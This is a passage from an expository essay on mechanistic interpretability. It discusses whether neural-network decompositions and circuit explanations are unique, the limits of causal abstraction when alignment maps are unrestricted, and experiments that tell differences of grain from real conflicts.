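The low figure for whole subcomponents overstates the disagreement between runs. The cosine similarity between two rank-one matrices is the similarity of their write directions multiplied by the similarity of their read directions, and 0.48 × 0.52 is only 0.25. Still, a typical subcomponent has no close counterpart in the other run. Transcoders trained in the usual way are much more repeatable, although they are the ones that split, so repeatability and resistance to splitting are evidently separate properties.

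Bushnaq and colleagues are unsure how seriously to take these numbers. They find a single correct decomposition appealing, but they suspect that neural networks have too much degeneracy for it, meaning that many different settings of the weights work equally well. There might then be many equally good decompositions. For example, if some small change to the weights has no effect on the output, we can add it to one component and subtract it from another. The components will still sum to the network and may still do the same jobs, but their directions will have changed.

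A realist would reply that these runs can't settle the question, because the decomposition isn't yet robust to the most damaging removals. Two imperfect decompositions may differ because each has its own errors. If later versions of VPD became more robust, greater similarity between runs would support realism, while runs that stayed just as different would make the pluralists' case much stronger.

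### Several explanations for one small network

Circuits raise the same issue. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether more than one explanation of a network can meet the usual standards for a good explanation. An explanation is identifiable if the evidence determines it uniquely. They used networks small enough that they could list every candidate explanation, and trained them on Boolean functions, which turn true-or-false inputs into a true-or-false output.

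"Everything, Everywhere, All at Once: Is Mechanistic Interpretability Identifiable?" found that explanations were not unique in any of the ways it tested. When the search started from circuits, several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. When it started from algorithms, several algorithms could match the same network, and one algorithm could match different subspaces of the network's activations.

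Different explanations of the same network can be compatible. For example, if a neuron is active only when both of its inputs are active, it computes AND when "active" means "true". When "active" means "false", the neuron computes OR, because its output is false only when both inputs are false. The two interpretations use different labels but make the same predictions about what the neuron will do. Similarly, if a network contains a main component and a backup, a circuit with the main component and a circuit with the backup may both do the task, and each describes a real part of the network.

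### Matching an algorithm to a network

When Méloux and colleagues say that an algorithm matches a network, they mean that it matches causally, which is stronger than giving the same outputs. The standard framework for this is causal abstraction, which Geiger and colleagues developed. It needs a network, an algorithm with named intermediate variables, and an alignment map, which specifies how the network's activations represent each variable. Researchers then test the match by swapping values:

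1. Run the algorithm and the network on one input.
2. Take the value that a variable has on a second input, insert it into the algorithm's run on the first, and note the new output.
3. Use the map to make the corresponding change to the network's activations, and note the network's new output.

The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if their outputs agree for all such swaps. Feng and Steinhardt ran a test of this general kind, in which exchanging two labels made a model say that Alice was in Bangkok.

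How much the test proves depends on the map. Suppose a network computes whether two bits, a and b, are different. Its first layer computes h = 2a + b, and later layers turn h into the answer. Someone proposes that h represents whether the bits match, and that the later layers reverse this to get the answer.

| a, b | h | Do the bits match? | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | yes | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | no | 1 |
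| 1, 0 | 2 | no | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 3 | yes | 0 |

If any map is allowed, we can use a table in which 0 and 3 mean "yes" and 1 and 2 mean "no". We set h to 0 to change the decision to "yes", and to 1 to change it to "no". Every swap then gives the right output, so the proposal passes. But h is only the two bits written as one number. Our table compares the bits at h, while the network doesn't compare them until later. A map that had to separate "yes" from "no" with a single cut-off on h would fail, because the "yes" values are at both ends.

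In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove more generally that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, any algorithm can be mapped onto any neural network if the map can be arbitrarily complicated. We would then learn nothing from a network passing the test. Most studies avoid this by using linear maps because they assume the linear representation hypothesis, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require linear maps. Without that assumption, Sutter and colleagues argue, we have no principled way to trade off the map's complexity against its accuracy.

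One way to defend the framework is to allow only linear maps, which gives the right answer in the example. But some networks appear to represent some properties nonlinearly, so this restriction could lead us to reject an algorithm that the network really does use. It is also sensible to test the map on new inputs, which exposes maps that have memorised their training examples. That wouldn't have helped with the two bits, because our table covers every possible input.

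A better safeguard is to fit the same kind of map to a network that can't do the task, just as researchers compare SAEs on trained and random networks. If the algorithm matches that network equally well, the map must be producing the match. Méloux and colleagues also point to a proposal that an explanation should satisfy several complementary criteria rather than a single test.

Williams and colleagues see causal abstraction as pluralist because it allows high-level and low-level descriptions of one network to serve different purposes. That is a fair reply to the complaint that several algorithms can fit, but it doesn't address Sutter and colleagues' worry that, without limits on the map, even the wrong algorithms fit. Sutter and colleagues conclude that causal abstraction needs to be combined with an assumption about how networks encode information, and that researchers should study that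 assumption directly.

### Differences of grain and real conflicts

Many disagreements between decompositions may be harmless, and we can often test this by experiment. We first look for a simple translation between two decompositions of the same network, which expresses the parts of one as combinations of the parts of the other. We then choose changes to the network that both can describe, write down what each predicts, and make the changes while the network processes text that we didn't use to find the translation. If the predictions always agree, the decompositions differ only in wording or in how finely they divide the network. If the predictions disagree, at least one decomposition is wrong about the network.

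Two descriptions of the two-neuron network y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) can differ in grain without contradicting each other. One treats the network as a single part that copies its input. The other divides it into P, which handles positive inputs, and N, which handles negative ones. The single part is P and N together. Both descriptions imply that halving the whole network's output gives x/2. Only the second lets us work out what happens when we remove N, but the first is consistent with that result.

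The experimenter who tried only positive inputs and concluded that P does everything would predict that removing N changes nothing. But when x = −2, removing N changes the output from −2 to 0. This is a real disagreement that different purposes can't explain.

We can apply the same test to the cases above. If a broad base64 latent and its three narrow replacements differ only in how finely they divide the same content, removing the broad one should have the same effect as removing all three. If removing the three impairs the model's handling of digits but removing the broad one doesn't, the broad latent isn't equivalent to the three combined. If the meta-SAE's decomposition of the Einstein direction is right, subtracting the German part should make the model worse at questions about his nationality without affecting its knowledge of his physics. If later layers use the direction as a whole,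 the same subtraction should weaken both.

Unstable latents need a slightly different experiment, in which a whole group is removed at once. If two runs have described one region with different directions, removing the group should have the same effect in both runs, even though no single latent has a counterpart. The choice of directions is harmless as long as the rest of the network treats the region as a unit, but not if a later neuron applies a threshold along one particular direction, because the network then treats that direction differently from the others. For VPD, researchers could remove each run's emoticon subcomponents in turn and check whether the same predictions get worse. This would be more informative than comparing directions, which can differ without affecting the output.

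Drori's pronoun circuits are an example of a real conflict. They looked like acceptable alternatives until he tested them on sentences with two names of the same gender, where many of the circuits failed but the full model mostly succeeded.

The test has the same weakness as causal abstraction, because a complicated enough translation could make almost any two decompositions agree. The translation therefore has to stay simple, and how simple is partly a matter of judgement. The choice of which changes to try also depends on what we want to know, as pluralists say. But once we have chosen the changes, the results don't depend on our purposes, which is much of what realists want.

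The best evidence for pluralism would be two decompositions of similar grain that both correctly predict the effects of every change but have no simple translation between them. The small networks that Méloux and colleagues studied may come closest, since several algorithms passed a causal test on the same network. To count, those algorithms would have to differ in more than their labels, unlike the AND and OR descriptions of one neuron.
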